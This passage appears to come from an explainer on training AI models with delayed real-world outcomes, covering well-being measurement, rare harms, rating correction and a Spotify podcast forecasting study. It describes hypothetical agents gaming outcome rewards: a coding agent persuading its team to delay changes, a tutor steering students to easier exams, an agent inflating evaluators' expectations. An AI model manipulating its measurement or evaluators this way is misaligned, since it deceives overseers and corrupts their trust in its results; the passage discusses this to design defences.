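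Denton and colleagues leave the hardest problems open, including how to turn the four parts into a reward. Diaries and repeated surveys can track well-being, but they are difficult to use at the scale of model training, and too much else happens in people's lives for researchers to trace a change in well-being to one model behavior. The results also tend to arrive after developers have finished the model. Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how to weigh a benefit now against a harm later, whose idea of well-being to use, and what to do when something good for the user is bad for others. Denton and colleagues don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of what is good for them, but they don't say what to do when the two conflict.

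### Harms that can't wait

Some outcomes are too serious to use as feedback. For example, developers should not test whether an assistant's advice about drug doses is safe by waiting to see whether people who follow it are poisoned. They need to block dangerous actions in advance, using rules, expert review and tests in simulations, even though this will sometimes block useful actions too.

Waiting is also a slow way to discover rare harms. If a harm occurs in a share p of cases, a developer needs about 3/p cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the 0.048% rate of acting on false beliefs that Sharma and colleagues reported, the developer would need about 6,250 conversations, and many more to learn which behavior caused the harm.

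Rewarding real outcomes also gives a model more reason to influence the measurement. In RLHS, the shopping assistant couldn't change what the world model predicted about a TV, but a real agent may have a month to affect the result that determines its reward. The coding agent could persuade the team to postpone difficult changes until after the measurement, and the tutor could steer students toward an easier exam. MONA's protection against such plans isn't available here, because restructuring gets credit only if training passes later reward back to earlier actions.

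Developers can make manipulation harder by using more than one measure and keeping the measurements out of the agent's reach. For example, an independent examiner could choose the exam. Developers could also require an evaluator to approve each risky step before the agent takes it, then use the outcome to decide how much to reward the approved steps. This would stop some harmful plans but, as with MONA, also some good ones.

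### Correcting quick ratings with slow results

A developer can rate every action immediately and follow a random sample of them to their real outcomes. If both use the same scale, the sample shows how far the ratings are off:

Corrected score = average rating of all cases + average of (outcome − rating) in the sample

The table applies this to the patch and to the two programs from earlier examples. In the first program, evaluators undervalue restructuring, and in the second, the agent has persuaded them to expect too much from it.

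| Action | Average rating | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Restructure the first program | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Restructure the second program | 5 | −4 | 1 |

The sample can be fairly small if the errors are large. If the gap between rating and outcome had a standard deviation of 4, following 400 cases of each action would estimate each correction to within about 0.4 points most of the time. But the cases have to be chosen at random, and people who drop out can bias the result.

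The correction also has to distinguish between the two programs. If the developer treated all restructuring alike and the two kinds were equally common, the average correction would be −0.5. The first program would then score 1.5 and the second 4.5, so the agent would still make the wrong choice both times. A useful correction needs some sign of which benefits are real, and that sign has to be visible when the evaluator gives the rating. One possible sign is the number of other files that depend on the restructured code.

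Spotify uses another mixed scheme for new podcasts, which don't yet have a 60-day record. The earlier system gave every new show the same default forecast until that record existed. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from patterns in the complete histories of older shows, then updates a new show's forecast each day as its listeners return or stay away.

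In simulations based on real listening data, they compared this method with one that used only whether people came back on the second day, and one that waited the full 60 days. When the selection of podcasts kept changing, the mixed method lost less than half as much potential listening as either alternative. In a live test against the system that waited, it led to over 50% more 60-day listening minutes per appearance of a recently released show on a user's screen.

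When the researchers removed what the method had learned from those older histories, it did no better in simulation than waiting. Spotify had millions of complete 60-day records, but AI developers have little comparable data on what happens to people's code, skills or relationships after a conversation. They would have to collect a first set of real outcomes before they could use early signs to avoid much of the waiting. They would also have to keep collecting outcomes as the model changed, because a correction learned from an old model's honest promises would overrate a new model that had learned to exaggerate.
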